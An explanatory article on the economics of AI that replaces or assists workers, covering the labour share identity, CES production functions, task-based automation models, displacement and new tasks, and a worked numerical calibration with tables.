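# How AI that replaces or assists workers changes total output and labour's share of income

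## Output, wages and the labour share: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over work that people do, or help them do it faster or better. Both change how much an economy produces, what workers earn, and how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and firms). Most of the ideas economists apply to AI come from earlier work on farm machinery and industrial robots, but their conclusions about AI differ widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) run one model of the US economy under three sets of assumptions. In the model, AI raises output in 2030 by 1.6 percent under the mildest assumptions and by 32 percent under the most extreme, compared with an economy without AI.

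### Output, productivity and the wage

Output is the value that an economy adds in a year. A bakery, for example, adds the price of its bread minus what it paid for flour and electricity. The sum of these contributions across the economy is gross domestic product (GDP). This value also becomes someone's income, so total output and total income are roughly equal.

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked or, more crudely, by the number of workers. It rises when workers get better tools, but also when they get more of the old ones. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, separates these two causes. Its growth equals the growth of output minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose labour grows by 1 percent, capital grows by 2 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income. Combined inputs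 then grow by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 percent, so if output grows by 3 percent, TFP grows by 1.6 percent. Robert Solow measured technological progress this way in 1957 (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022, *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*). Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes the effects of anything else the measured inputs miss.

The weights in that sum are the factor shares. The labour share is the fraction of income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the rest. If w is average pay, L the number of workers and Y output, total pay is w × L and the labour share is wL/Y. Rearranging gives an identity on which much of the debate about AI and wages turns:

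wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose an economy of 100 workers produces $10 million a year. Output per worker is $100,000, and with a labour share of 60 percent the average wage is $60,000. New machines then raise output to $13 million, while the labour share falls to 50 percent. Output per worker is now $130,000 and the average wage is $65,000. Workers earn about 8 percent more, while the income of capital owners rises by 62.5 percent, from $4 million to $6.5 million. If output had risen by less than 20 percent, the same fall in the labour share would have lowered the average wage.

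The identity holds by arithmetic in any year, whatever caused the change, so we cannot use it to predict whether output will rise enough to offset a fall in labour's share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that it usually does, but they need a theory of production and data on capital to reach that conclusion.

The wage in the identity is also an average across all workers, from cleaners to chief executives. It measures pay in units of what the economy produces, but workers spend their pay on consumer goods, whose prices can move differently. Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague's *Estimating the US labor share* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2017) found that US labour productivity had grown 1.1 percentage points a year faster than real hourly pay since 2000. The falling labour share accounted for 0.6 points of this gap, and the difference between the price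 indices for output and consumer goods accounted for 0.5.

### Tasks, automation and augmentation

Software can usually do only part of a job, so economists break jobs into tasks. A task is a unit of work that either a person or capital can do, such as reviewing a contract. A commercial lawyer reviews contracts, but she also negotiates, advises clients and appears in court.

Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to review a contract at $150 an hour, or $600. With an AI system that flags unusual clauses for her to check, she finishes in two hours, so the review costs $300, leaving aside the software fee. This is augmentation, because a worker still performs the task and AI raises her output on it. Suppose instead that her firm sends routine leases straight to the system, no lawyer reads them, and each one costs $300 to process. This is automation, because capital now performs a task that a worker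 used to perform. One firm can do both, automating its lease reviews while the lawyer uses AI to help her review merger agreements.

The client saves $300 in either case. Korinek and colleagues show that equal cost savings raise TFP by the same amount, to a first approximation, whether they come from automation or from augmentation. The difference lies in who receives the $300 that the client still pays. Under augmentation it is the lawyer's pay, and under automation it is income for the owner of the system. (In practice some of it pays engineers. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the theory, notes that economists can extend the models to let machines need workers of their own.)

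In task models, firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A worker's cost per review is the wage divided by the number of reviews she completes. For capital, it is the rental rate, the price of using a unit of capital for a year, divided by the number of reviews that unit completes. So a higher wage or a lower rental rate moves some borderline tasks to machines even if the technology doesn't change.

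### Substitutes, complements and the CES function

Machines can compete with workers or make them more valuable. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of substitutes, and autopilots and pilots as an example of complements. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how easily firms can substitute one for the other. It is the percentage by which capital per worker rises when the wage rises by 1 percent relative to the rental rate of capital. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent rise in the relative wage leads firms to use about 20 percent more capital per worker, compared with about 5 percent more if the elasticity is 0.5.

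An input's income is its price times its quantity. When the elasticity of substitution is above one, quantities change proportionally more than prices, so an input that becomes cheaper and more plentiful takes a larger share of income. When the elasticity is below one, that input's share shrinks. At exactly one, its share stays the same because the changes in price and quantity cancel.

Economists usually work this out with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which Autor and Kausik write as

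Y = A × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K capital, L labour and A total factor productivity. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The number ρ sets the elasticity between capital and labour, which equals 1/(1 − ρ); call it η. If competition leads firms to pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the shares follow:

capital share ÷ labour share = [α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^ρ

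In this example, α is 0.4 and units are chosen so that K and L both start at 1. The labour share therefore starts at 60 percent whatever the elasticity. Capital per worker then doubles and nothing else changes.

| Elasticity between capital and labour (η) | Labour share afterwards | Change in output per worker | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | +25% | +56% |
| 1 | 60% | +32% | +32% |
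| 2 | 51% | +36% | +17% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling capital makes labour relatively scarce, so wages rise by more than the whole gain in output and capital income per worker falls by about a fifth. With an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls by nine points, but the wage still rises because the gain in output per worker outweighs the fall in the share.

### Two elasticities that are easy to confuse

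The same CES form can also combine the outputs of many tasks, such as contracts reviewed, deals negotiated and cases argued, instead of K and L. The elasticity, σ from here on, then measures how readily buyers shift from one task's output to another's when relative prices change. If contract reviews become very cheap, clients will order more of them, but a merger still needs someone to negotiate it. Many modellers therefore set σ below one, which makes tasks gross complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that total output then stays finite even with an infinite quantity of every task but one, because the scarcest task is a weak link that limits the total.

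Within a single task, by contrast, the lawyer and the system are perfect substitutes in these models, and one or the other reviews the lease. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) explicitly warns against reading σ as an elasticity between capital and labour within a task.

The economy-wide elasticity η combines both kinds of response. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the wage rises by 10 percent relative to the rental rate. Work done by people becomes more expensive, so buyers shift somewhat towards the output of machines, and capital per worker rises by about 5 percent. Firms also hand some borderline tasks to machines. If this raises capital per worker by another 3 percent, η is 0.8. Restrepo derives the general result that η equals σ plus the substitution at borderline tasks, so η can never be lower than σ, though it may well be below one.

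Confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. If leases are only one part of a deal, an AI system that replaces a lawyer on them doesn't show that capital and labour are near-perfect substitutes in the whole economy. Nor do estimates of η below one (published values run from about 0.5 to 1.5), read with the top row of the table, show that better machines must raise labour's share. The table shows the effect of more capital doing the same tasks, but automation lets capital do additional tasks, which in the CES function means a higher α. Restrepo shows that this lowers the labour share of the firms that automate whether η is above or below one.

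Grossman and Oberfield separate the two effects in one formula. The percentage change in the ratio of labour's share to capital's share equals the shift in demand towards labour at given prices, plus (η − 1) times the percentage change in the rental rate relative to the wage. Suppose new software shifts demand away from labour by 15 percent, the wage still rises by 10 percent relative to the rental rate, and η is 0.5. The price response offsets 5 points of the shift, so the ratio falls by about 10 percent and a labour share of 60 percent falls to roughly 57.6 percent.

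Modellers define the boundaries of a task differently. Korinek and colleagues treat an AI system's review and a lawyer's review as separate products, with the same elasticity of substitution (σ = 0.5) as any other two tasks. That seems a strong assumption for routine leases and a more natural one where clients care who did the work.

### How statisticians measure the labour share

Measuring the labour share involves choices about what to count as labour income and what to count as output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides the pay and benefits of everyone working in the nonfarm business sector by that sector's output.

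Self-employed people's income is the hardest to divide between labour and capital. A plumber with her own van earns a single income that combines pay for her work with a return on the van and the business. The bureau assumes that her work earns the average hourly pay of employees and counts the rest as capital income. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this method assigned the self-employed more pay than their entire income, so their implied capital income was negative. Grossman and Oberfield cite work by Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin that traces about a third of the apparent fall in the US labour share to this method combined with a decline in self-employed hours. The choice of method also affects the level of the share. The OECD's *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates* matches the self-employed to employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raises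 the estimated US share by 2.5 percentage points.

Labour's share also depends on whether income is measured before or after depreciation, the part of each year's output that only replaces worn-out equipment and reaches neither workers nor owners. Gross measures include depreciation and net measures subtract it, so labour's gross and net shares can move in opposite directions. If output is 100, pay is 60 and depreciation is 15, labour receives 60 percent of gross income and 70.6 percent of net income. If depreciation then rises to 20 and pay falls to 57, the gross share falls to 57 percent but the net share rises to 71.3 percent. Software and computers wear out or go out of date quickly, so the distinction matters more as firms buy more of them. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation think tank, puts employees' pay in the second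 quarter of 2026 at 50.4 percent of gross US income and 68.3 percent of income net of depreciation and taxes. The net share is closer to what people can spend, while the gross share is the better guide to whether pay keeps up with productivity.

Measures of the labour share also differ in how much of the economy they cover. The bureau's headline series covers about three-quarters of it. It leaves out government and nonprofit organisations because statisticians estimate their output largely from what they pay their staff, which pushes their labour share towards 100 percent. A measure of the whole economy includes them. It also includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which the accounts treat as a return to capital although most of it goes to working households. Some researchers use only the corporate sector, which excludes both unincorporated businesses and homeowners'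 notional rent. Grossman and Oberfield report that even in this sector, owners who relabelled their pay as profit for tax reasons account for an estimated 1.6 percentage points of the decline in the labour share.

### Why economists long treated the share as constant

For most of the twentieth century these difficulties seemed to matter little, because labour's share hardly moved. John Maynard Keynes called its stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor put it first on his list of regularities of economic growth in 1961. The stability was surprising because machinery, incomes and industries had changed enormously, and because labour shares differed widely across industries.

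Economists then built theories around the constant labour share. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas had proposed their production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), in 1928 partly because it reproduces constant shares. It is the CES function with an elasticity of exactly one, so labour receives 1 − α of income however much capital or TFP grows. Economists also had an explanation that did not need an elasticity of one. If new technology only makes workers more effective, and savers supply capital until its return is back to its original level, the wage absorbs the whole gain and the shares end up unchanged. Garga and Olivei, in the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), describe the constant share as a defining feature of widely used growth models.

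The weakness of the Cobb–Douglas function became clear when labour shares fell in many rich countries from the 1980s onward. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe, the function rules out by construction any technology that benefits capital at labour's expense. The CES function removed that restriction, but the usual CES model still takes α as given. To explain why α might rise, economists had to look at which tasks pass from workers to machines.

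## How automation moves income from workers to capital

In a task model, the weight α depends on how much of the economy's work machines perform. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built a theory of growth on inventions that reduce the labour a task needs but raise the capital it needs. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put his model in its simplest form, where output is a product of n tasks:

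Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

X₁ is the quantity of the first task and α₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to one. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is one, and each task's share of spending stays fixed even if its price falls. Each unit of a task takes one unit of labour, or one unit of capital once the task is automated. If firms allocate workers and machines to maximise profit, the formula reduces to Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), apart from a constant, where α is the combined weight of the automated tasks.

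Suppose there are ten tasks of equal weight and machines perform four of them. Capital receives 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent. When machines take over a fifth task, labour's share falls to 50 percent.

Automation also speeds up growth in this model. If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), because higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again. If g is 1 percent a year, growth rises from 1.67 to 2 percent when machines take over the fifth task. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so the model implies that growth and capital's share should both have kept rising, but for most of the twentieth century they did not. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, acknowledge that labour's share falls to zero in the long run in the 1998 model.

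### Which tasks machines take over

Because each task goes to whichever is cheaper, worker or machine, the rule is that capital performs a task if

capital's productivity ÷ labour's productivity > rental rate ÷ wage

where both productivities refer to that task. Take the lawyer at $150 an hour and suppose her firm can rent the AI system for $37.50 an hour. The right-hand side is 0.25, so the system gets every task on which it does more than a quarter as much in an hour as she does. Suppose it works half as fast as she does on leases. It needs eight hours where she needs four, but the review costs $300 instead of $600. On merger agreements, where it works a tenth as fast, she is still cheaper.

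If we rank all tasks by the ratio on the left, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best, the rule splits the ranking at a point called the threshold in task models. Machines perform all the tasks before the threshold, and people perform the rest.

Where wages are lower, fewer tasks meet the threshold for automation. In a country where lawyers earn $60 an hour, a lease review by a person costs $240, so firms do not use the same $300 system. Zeira focused mainly on this difference between countries. Firms adopt labour-saving machines only where productivity, and therefore the wage, is already high, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries.

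AI moves the threshold by making capital more productive at tasks that people perform. If it halves the time the system needs for a lease, the cost falls to $150 and the lawyers in the poorer country lose that work too. Machines can also improve at tasks they already perform, which makes those tasks cheaper without displacing anyone. Korinek and colleagues leave out such improvements in the tasks that capital performed before 2024, and note that they could add to growth and support labour's share.

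Automation can slow itself down because firms compare the cost of a machine with the wage it would save. In Nakamura and Zeira's model, each further task needs a more expensive machine, and wages depend on how many tasks people still perform. If inventors automated tasks faster than new ones appeared, wages would eventually be too low for the next machine to be worth buying.

### Displacement, productivity and so-so automation

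Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made this framework standard in papers from 2018 and 2019. They distinguished between automation's different effects on the demand for labour, and most later work on AI uses their terms.

Suppose companies pay people $100 million a year to answer customers' calls, and then an automated system takes over all the calls. The displacement effect is the fall in labour's share of income as capital replaces workers in this task. The companies stop paying the $100 million in wages whether the system costs $40 million a year or $98 million.

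The productivity effect depends on how much automation saves. At a cost of $40 million, it leaves customers and companies with $60 million more to spend on other things, many of them made by people. Zeira's model already contained a version of this effect, in which workers in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so they become more productive and firms want to hire more of them.

If the system costs $98 million and the staff it replaces cost $100 million, the company saves only $2 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation. The company would still adopt the system because it is cheaper than the staff, but workers lose as much work as they would to a cheaper system, and the small saving creates almost no new demand. Automation that saves little can therefore be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot, particularly when capital is scarce.

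### New tasks

Labour's share has survived two centuries of machinery, though lasting displacement alone should have reduced it to very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this is because of reinstatement, in which people also invent new tasks and workers perform them first. In their 2018 model, researchers can look for ways to automate old tasks or for new tasks. If both kinds of discovery arrive at the same pace, the fraction of tasks that machines perform stays constant, and so does labour's share.

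In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo used this framework to break down past changes in US labour demand. No statistical agency records tasks moving between workers and machines, so they inferred these shifts from labour's share of income within each industry. They removed the part of each change in that share that wages and the cost of capital could explain, then counted the remaining falls as displacement (automation taking over workers' tasks) and the remaining rises as reinstatement (new tasks for workers). By this measure, as Korinek and colleagues summarise it, reinstatement roughly kept pace with displacement between 1947 and 1987, but was only about half as large between 1987 and 2017.

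When an industry automates old tasks and creates new ones in the same years, the method captures only the net effect, so both effects are probably larger than the estimates. Anything else that lowers an industry's labour share, such as a rise in profit margins, can also be mistaken for displacement. The slowdown in new tasks is therefore an interpretation of the accounts, though a plausible one.

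Aghion and colleagues explain the stable shares of labour and capital without relying on new tasks. They set σ below one, so spending on a task falls as it becomes cheaper. Automation raises capital's share at first, but as capital accumulates, the automated tasks become cheap and spending moves towards the tasks that still need people. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, yet capital's share levels off at about a third. They say that either force can outweigh the other, depending on how fast automation proceeds, and that economists do not know enough to say which will.

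Under the first explanation, labour's share depends on whether people find new work as fast as AI automates the old. Under the second, it could hold steady even without new tasks, provided automated work becomes very cheap and buyers cannot do without the work that isn't automated.

New tasks are hard to combine with a σ below one. Nakamura and Zeira let the number of tasks grow, and find that firms will adopt new tasks only if σ is above one. When tasks are complements, a longer list only adds work that must be finished before anything is produced, so nobody would pay to extend it. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by keeping the number of tasks fixed, so that each new task replaces an old one that machines performed. Korinek and colleagues do the same, so their model can have both new tasks and a σ of 0.5.

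### Putting numbers on the effects

Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five quantities:

- *Affected tasks* (m) are the tasks on which AI can be used, as a fraction of all the tasks that people performed before AI, weighted by pay. The authors estimate 14 percent for mid-2026, from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work.
- *Diffusion* (d) is the fraction of instances of those tasks on which AI is actually in use. An instance is a single performance, such as one contract review. Their estimate is 10 percent, so AI performed about 1.4 percent of all instances (m × d).
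- *The gain per task* (a) is the fall in the cost of each such instance, measured in logarithms. They put it at 0.30 to 0.45 for mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms. Estimates from conversations with Claude alone are about four times as high.
- *The automation share* (ψ) is the fraction of AI-performed instances that capital performs outright. The rest is augmentation. About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, and about three-quarters of the use by software that calls the model directly.
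- *The reinstatement ratio* (n here, ρ in their paper) is the quantity of new tasks for people per automated task.

A gain of 0.45 log points means the natural logarithm of the cost falls by 0.45, so a review that cost $100 now costs about $64. A small log change is nearly the same as a percentage change, so 0.05 is about 5 percent.

To a first approximation, the log changes in labour's share and in output per worker, compared with an economy without AI, are

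labour share: −(1 − n)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ)(s_K/s_L)Δr

output per worker: mda + (1 − n)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K/s_L)Δr

Here s_K and s_L are the starting shares of capital and labour, and Δr is the log change in the rental rate.

The first term for the labour share is displacement. Automated instances make up ψmd of labour's work, and the new tasks restore a fraction n of that. The gain a does not appear in this term, because labour loses the pay for an automated instance however small the saving.

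The second term is the weak-link effect. Automated work becomes cheaper relative to the work that people still do, by ψmda on average. If σ is below one, buyers then spend a larger share of their money on people's work. The term is zero when σ is exactly one, as in Zeira's simplest case, and negative when σ is above one.

In the third term, a higher rental rate makes the tasks done by capital more expensive. When σ is below one, a larger share of spending then goes to those tasks, so capital's share of income rises and labour's falls.

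The first term in the increase in output per worker is mda, the total cost saving relative to labour's initial pay. The displacement term appears again with the opposite sign, because when capital takes over some tasks, the workers who performed them can do more of the others, and the economy uses more capital per worker. The next term reduces this effect slightly, since automated tasks need less capital when they become cheaper. The last term accounts for the investment that firms forgo if capital becomes more expensive.

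By the identity between wage, labour share and output per worker, the log change in the wage is the sum of the two equations. Displacement and the weak-link effect cancel, which leaves

wage: mda − (s_K/s_L)Δr

So automation affects the average wage in two ways only, through the cost saving and through the rental rate.

### A worked example

Suppose AI affects 30 percent of labour's tasks and performs 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, or 12 percent of labour's work. It lowers the cost of each instance it performs by 0.45 log points. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, labour starts with 60 percent of income, and no new tasks appear. The rental rate of capital stays the same because investors supply as much capital as firms want at the old return.

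The table shows the equations' results for three values of the automation share. Changes in the wage and output are log changes multiplied by 100. All figures are illustrative approximations.

| How firms use AI | Wage | Output per worker | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure augmentation (ψ = 0) | +5.4 | +5.4 | 60% |
| Even split (ψ = 0.5) | +5.4 | +10.1 | 57% |
| Pure automation (ψ = 1) | +5.4 | +14.7 | 55% |

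For pure automation, displacement lowers labour's share by 0.12, and the weak-link effect raises it by 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.027. The net change is −0.093, which lowers the share from 60 percent to about 55 percent.

The wage rises by the same amount in every row, even when machines take over the whole 12 percent, because the rise depends on how much AI saves and not on whether a worker or a machine now performs the cheaper tasks. Consider a basket of goods that costs $100 to produce, $60 of it wages and $40 payments for capital. AI saves 0.12 × 0.45 = 5.4 percent of the wage part, or $3.24. Competition prevents firms from keeping this as profit. The owners of capital receive the same rental rate as before, because any higher return would attract more capital until the return fell back. The whole saving therefore goes into a higher wage, which rises by 5.4 percent.

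The additional output under automation comes from additional capital. Suppose each worker initially produces $100,000, of which $60,000 is her wage and $40,000 goes to capital. Pure augmentation raises output per worker to about $105,500 and pure automation raises it to about $115,800, but her wage is $63,300 in both cases. Capital therefore receives $42,200 under augmentation and $52,500 under automation. Since the rental rate has not changed, capital income can rise from $40,000 to $52,500 only if the economy uses 31 percent more capital.

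The higher output under automation requires more capital, which has to be financed and maintained, so it is not a free gain for capital owners. In Korinek and colleagues' calibration, capital worth $100 rents for $11.50 a year, of which $5 covers depreciation. Capital income is $10,300 higher under automation than under augmentation, and about $4,500 of that difference replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining $5,800 or so is the ordinary return on the savings that financed the capital.

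The contrast is sharper with so-so automation. If machines take over the same 12 percent of labour's work but cut its cost by only 0.05 log points, the wage rises by just 0.6 percent and labour's share falls to 53 percent. Output per worker still rises by about 12 percent, because investors have provided machines to do work that people used to do. Total factor productivity, which subtracts the contribution of the added capital, rises by less than half a percent. Output per worker is therefore a poor measure of how useful this kind of automation is.

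For a given amount of work that passes to machines, labour keeps a larger share of total income the more the machines reduce costs. The first-order equations become unreliable for large savings, so the figures here come from the paper's exact solution for pure automation at a fixed rental rate. Labour's share ends at 54.3 percent with a saving of 0.45 log points, and at 57.4 percent with a saving of 2 log points, which cuts the cost of the automated tasks by 86 percent. As that cost approaches zero, labour's share returns to 60 percent, because buyers then spend almost nothing on those tasks.

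This depends on σ being below one. If σ were 1.5, buyers would shift so strongly towards the cheap automated tasks that labour's share would fall to about 52 percent in the original example instead of 55, though the wage would still rise by 5.4 percent. The value of 0.5 comes from an estimate by Anders Humlum across three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates exceed one. None of these studies had data on how buyers choose between work done by AI and work done by a person, so the size and even the sign of the weak-link effect are less certain than displacement.

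The exact solution also shows how accurate the approximations are. The wage rises by 4.9 log points (hundredths of a log unit) with pure augmentation, 5.1 with an even split and 5.4 with pure automation. These figures differ slightly because a higher wage makes augmented tasks more expensive again, while the cost of automated tasks depends on the fixed rental rate.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison leaves out the adjustment period. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most such models compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after it has adjusted. In the example, everyone who loses work to AI has already moved to other tasks at the new wage, and investors have installed the additional capital. In practice, some of these workers would spend months unemployed or lack the skills for the available jobs, and the average wage of those in work would not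 reflect this.

### Adding new tasks to the example

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that half as many new tasks appeared as were automated from 1987 to 2017. If the same ratio holds for AI, net displacement under pure automation falls from 12 to 6 percent of labour's work, and labour's share ends at about 58 percent instead of 55. If new tasks fully keep pace with automation, as they roughly did from 1947 to 1987, there is no net displacement, and the weak-link effect raises labour's share to nearly 62 percent.

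Labour's share of income stays at 60 percent if workers gain nearly four new tasks for every five that AI automates. They don't need a new task for every one automated, because cheaper automated work already returns some income to labour. With so-so automation, which barely lowers costs, this effect almost disappears, and new tasks have to replace nearly all the automated ones.

The wage rises by 5.4 percent whatever the reinstatement ratio, but output per worker rises by 14.7 percent with no reinstatement, 8.7 percent with half and only 2.7 percent with full reinstatement. New tasks therefore appear to make the economy poorer, which is hard to believe because firms would have little reason to introduce them if they did.

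The result follows from how Korinek and colleagues model new tasks. Each new task costs as much per unit as the work people already do and replaces a task that capital performed. It therefore returns income to labour and reduces the need for capital, but adds no other benefit. A new medical treatment, for example, would count only as work for the people who provide it, and its benefit to patients would not appear in output. If new tasks do bring such benefits, the equations understate how much reinstatement adds to output and wages.

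## Why assisting workers can also reduce the demand for them

In the worked example, augmentation raised the average wage by 5.4 percent and left labour's share at 60 percent, but the wage figure assumes that workers have already moved to where they are needed. With an elasticity across tasks of 0.5, buyers want only somewhat more of the work that AI makes cheaper, while people need much less time to do it. In the same example, people end up spending nearly a fifth less time on the tasks where AI assists them and slightly more on everything else. A lawyer whose job consists mostly of assisted tasks may have to find another job, even though AI has not taken over any of her work.

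### How much demand has to grow

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition under which an industry hires more people as they become more productive. Suppose labour is the only input and each worker produces A units an hour. Competition keeps the price at w/A, the wage cost of one unit. If buyers want D units at that price, the industry needs L = D/A hours of work. When A rises by 1 percent, each unit takes 1 percent less time and costs 1 percent less. Buyers respond by purchasing ε percent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. At a given wage, therefore,

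percentage change in employment ≈ (ε − 1) × percentage change in productivity

Employment grows if ε is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

Suppose 100 lawyers, each working 40 hours a week, review 1,000 contracts a week. Each review takes four hours and costs the client $600. An AI system then halves the time per review. The price falls to $300 if the system is free, but only to $450 if it costs $150 per review.

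| Price elasticity of demand | Reviews a week, free system | Lawyers needed, free system | Lawyers needed, system costs $150 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | 77 |
| 2.5 | 5,657 | 283 | 103 |

With a free system, an elasticity of 1.5 creates 41 jobs and an elasticity of 0.5 destroys 29. With the fee, the price falls by only a quarter, but clients must still order twice as many reviews to keep 100 lawyers busy, so the elasticity has to exceed about 2.4. Rent, insurance and any other cost that AI does not reduce also raise the required elasticity.

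The elasticity can also change over time. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills needed more workers. Makers of broadwoven fabrics still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Trade explains some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand. He argues that demand changes this way because people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, many people cannot afford a second set of clothes, so a lower price leads to many more purchases. Once they have enough clothes and curtains, a further price cut increases sales only a little. Employment in steel and cars also rose for decades and then fell.

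If AI follows this pattern, employment should hold up best in services that many people now go without because of the price. Legal advice for tenants may be one of them. Companies that already have every contract reviewed would probably not buy much more review if the price fell.

Even where demand is elastic enough to preserve jobs in the long run, employment may fall at first if prices fall slowly. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, models an economy in which only one sector adopts AI. Households spend a fixed fraction of their money on that sector, so demand has an elasticity of exactly one, and employment there would not change if prices fell in step with costs. But firms at first pass on only part of the saving, so sales grow too little to keep everyone employed. Because wages in the model cannot fall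 in the short run, augmentation causes unemployment.

Automation causes more unemployment than augmentation that would add the same amount to output at full employment. To restore full employment, the central bank would have to cut interest rates by 3.34 percentage points after automation, compared with 1.48 points after augmentation. Part of this difference arises because the model holds each sector's capital fixed, so capital becomes more expensive when firms automate.

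When AI competes for whole jobs, unemployment can rise substantially even if the elasticity is slightly above one. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers applying for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5 but by only 0.7 points when it is 4, although AI does about a third of the work in both cases. With the lower elasticity, people lose roughly 22 jobs, 13 through reduced hiring and the rest through layoffs.

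### The tasks that remain

So far the lawyer has had a single task. Real jobs combine tasks that need different amounts of training, and one person usually has to do all of them. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that how automation affects pay depends on which of these tasks it removes.

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in American offices. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving, which needs specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

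| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain both rows by the supply of workers. When automation removes a job's easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the rest, so pay rises and the number of workers falls. When it removes the difficult tasks, many more people qualify, and the newcomers push pay down.

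To test this across 303 occupations, they compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task needs by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, reasoning that experts develop their own vocabulary. When an occupation lost inexpert tasks, its pay tended to rise relative to other occupations and its employment tended to fall. When it lost expert tasks, the reverse tended to happen. Separately from these changes in expertise, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained employed fewer people, but their pay did not fall.

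The theory assumes that demand for each occupation's work has an elasticity above one. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, which is Bessen's explanation. The rise in clerks' pay fits the supply explanation better, but average pay would also rise if the least skilled clerks left, even if nobody received a raise.

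In lecture slides on the same model, Autor and Thompson (2026) show how automation can first raise and then lower the pay of one group of experts. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least expertise and moves on to those that need more. An expert's pay rises as machines take over the easier parts of her job, because she spends more of her time on what only experts can do. When automation reaches her most difficult task, her pay drops abruptly and inexpert workers enter the occupation. A period of rising pay is therefore weak evidence that AI will continue to complement an occupation.

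### When more people can do the same work

AI can also make a task easier without removing it from anyone's job. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. In their model, simplification lowers the skill a task requires and is distinct from augmentation and automation. Radiologists may face all three at once if AI helps them detect abnormalities (augmentation), screens some images by itself (automation) and makes reports easier to write (simplification).

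Simplification can harm a worker even when AI also makes her more productive. Suppose the AI system halves the time the lawyer needs to review a contract, so that she does it in two hours, for $300. A paralegal who earns $50 an hour could not have reviewed the contract before, but with the same system she can do it in four hours, for $200. To match that price, the lawyer would have to cut her rate for this task by a third, from $150 an hour to $100.

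Althoff and Reichardt estimated their model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, and used language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent. Automation and augmentation produce most of that gain but barely change one occupation's pay relative to another's. Simplification changes relative pay a great deal, and the occupations that gain the most jobs often have the largest falls in relative pay. Simplification also narrows pay gaps across the economy.

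However, the average gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent when Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for less skilled workers. Simplification would also leave people fewer demanding tasks to learn from, a drawback that appears only over a career.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) describe AI's effect on an occupation's pay as a "productivity–scarcity race". AI raises the value of what each worker produces but also enlarges the pool of people who could do the job.

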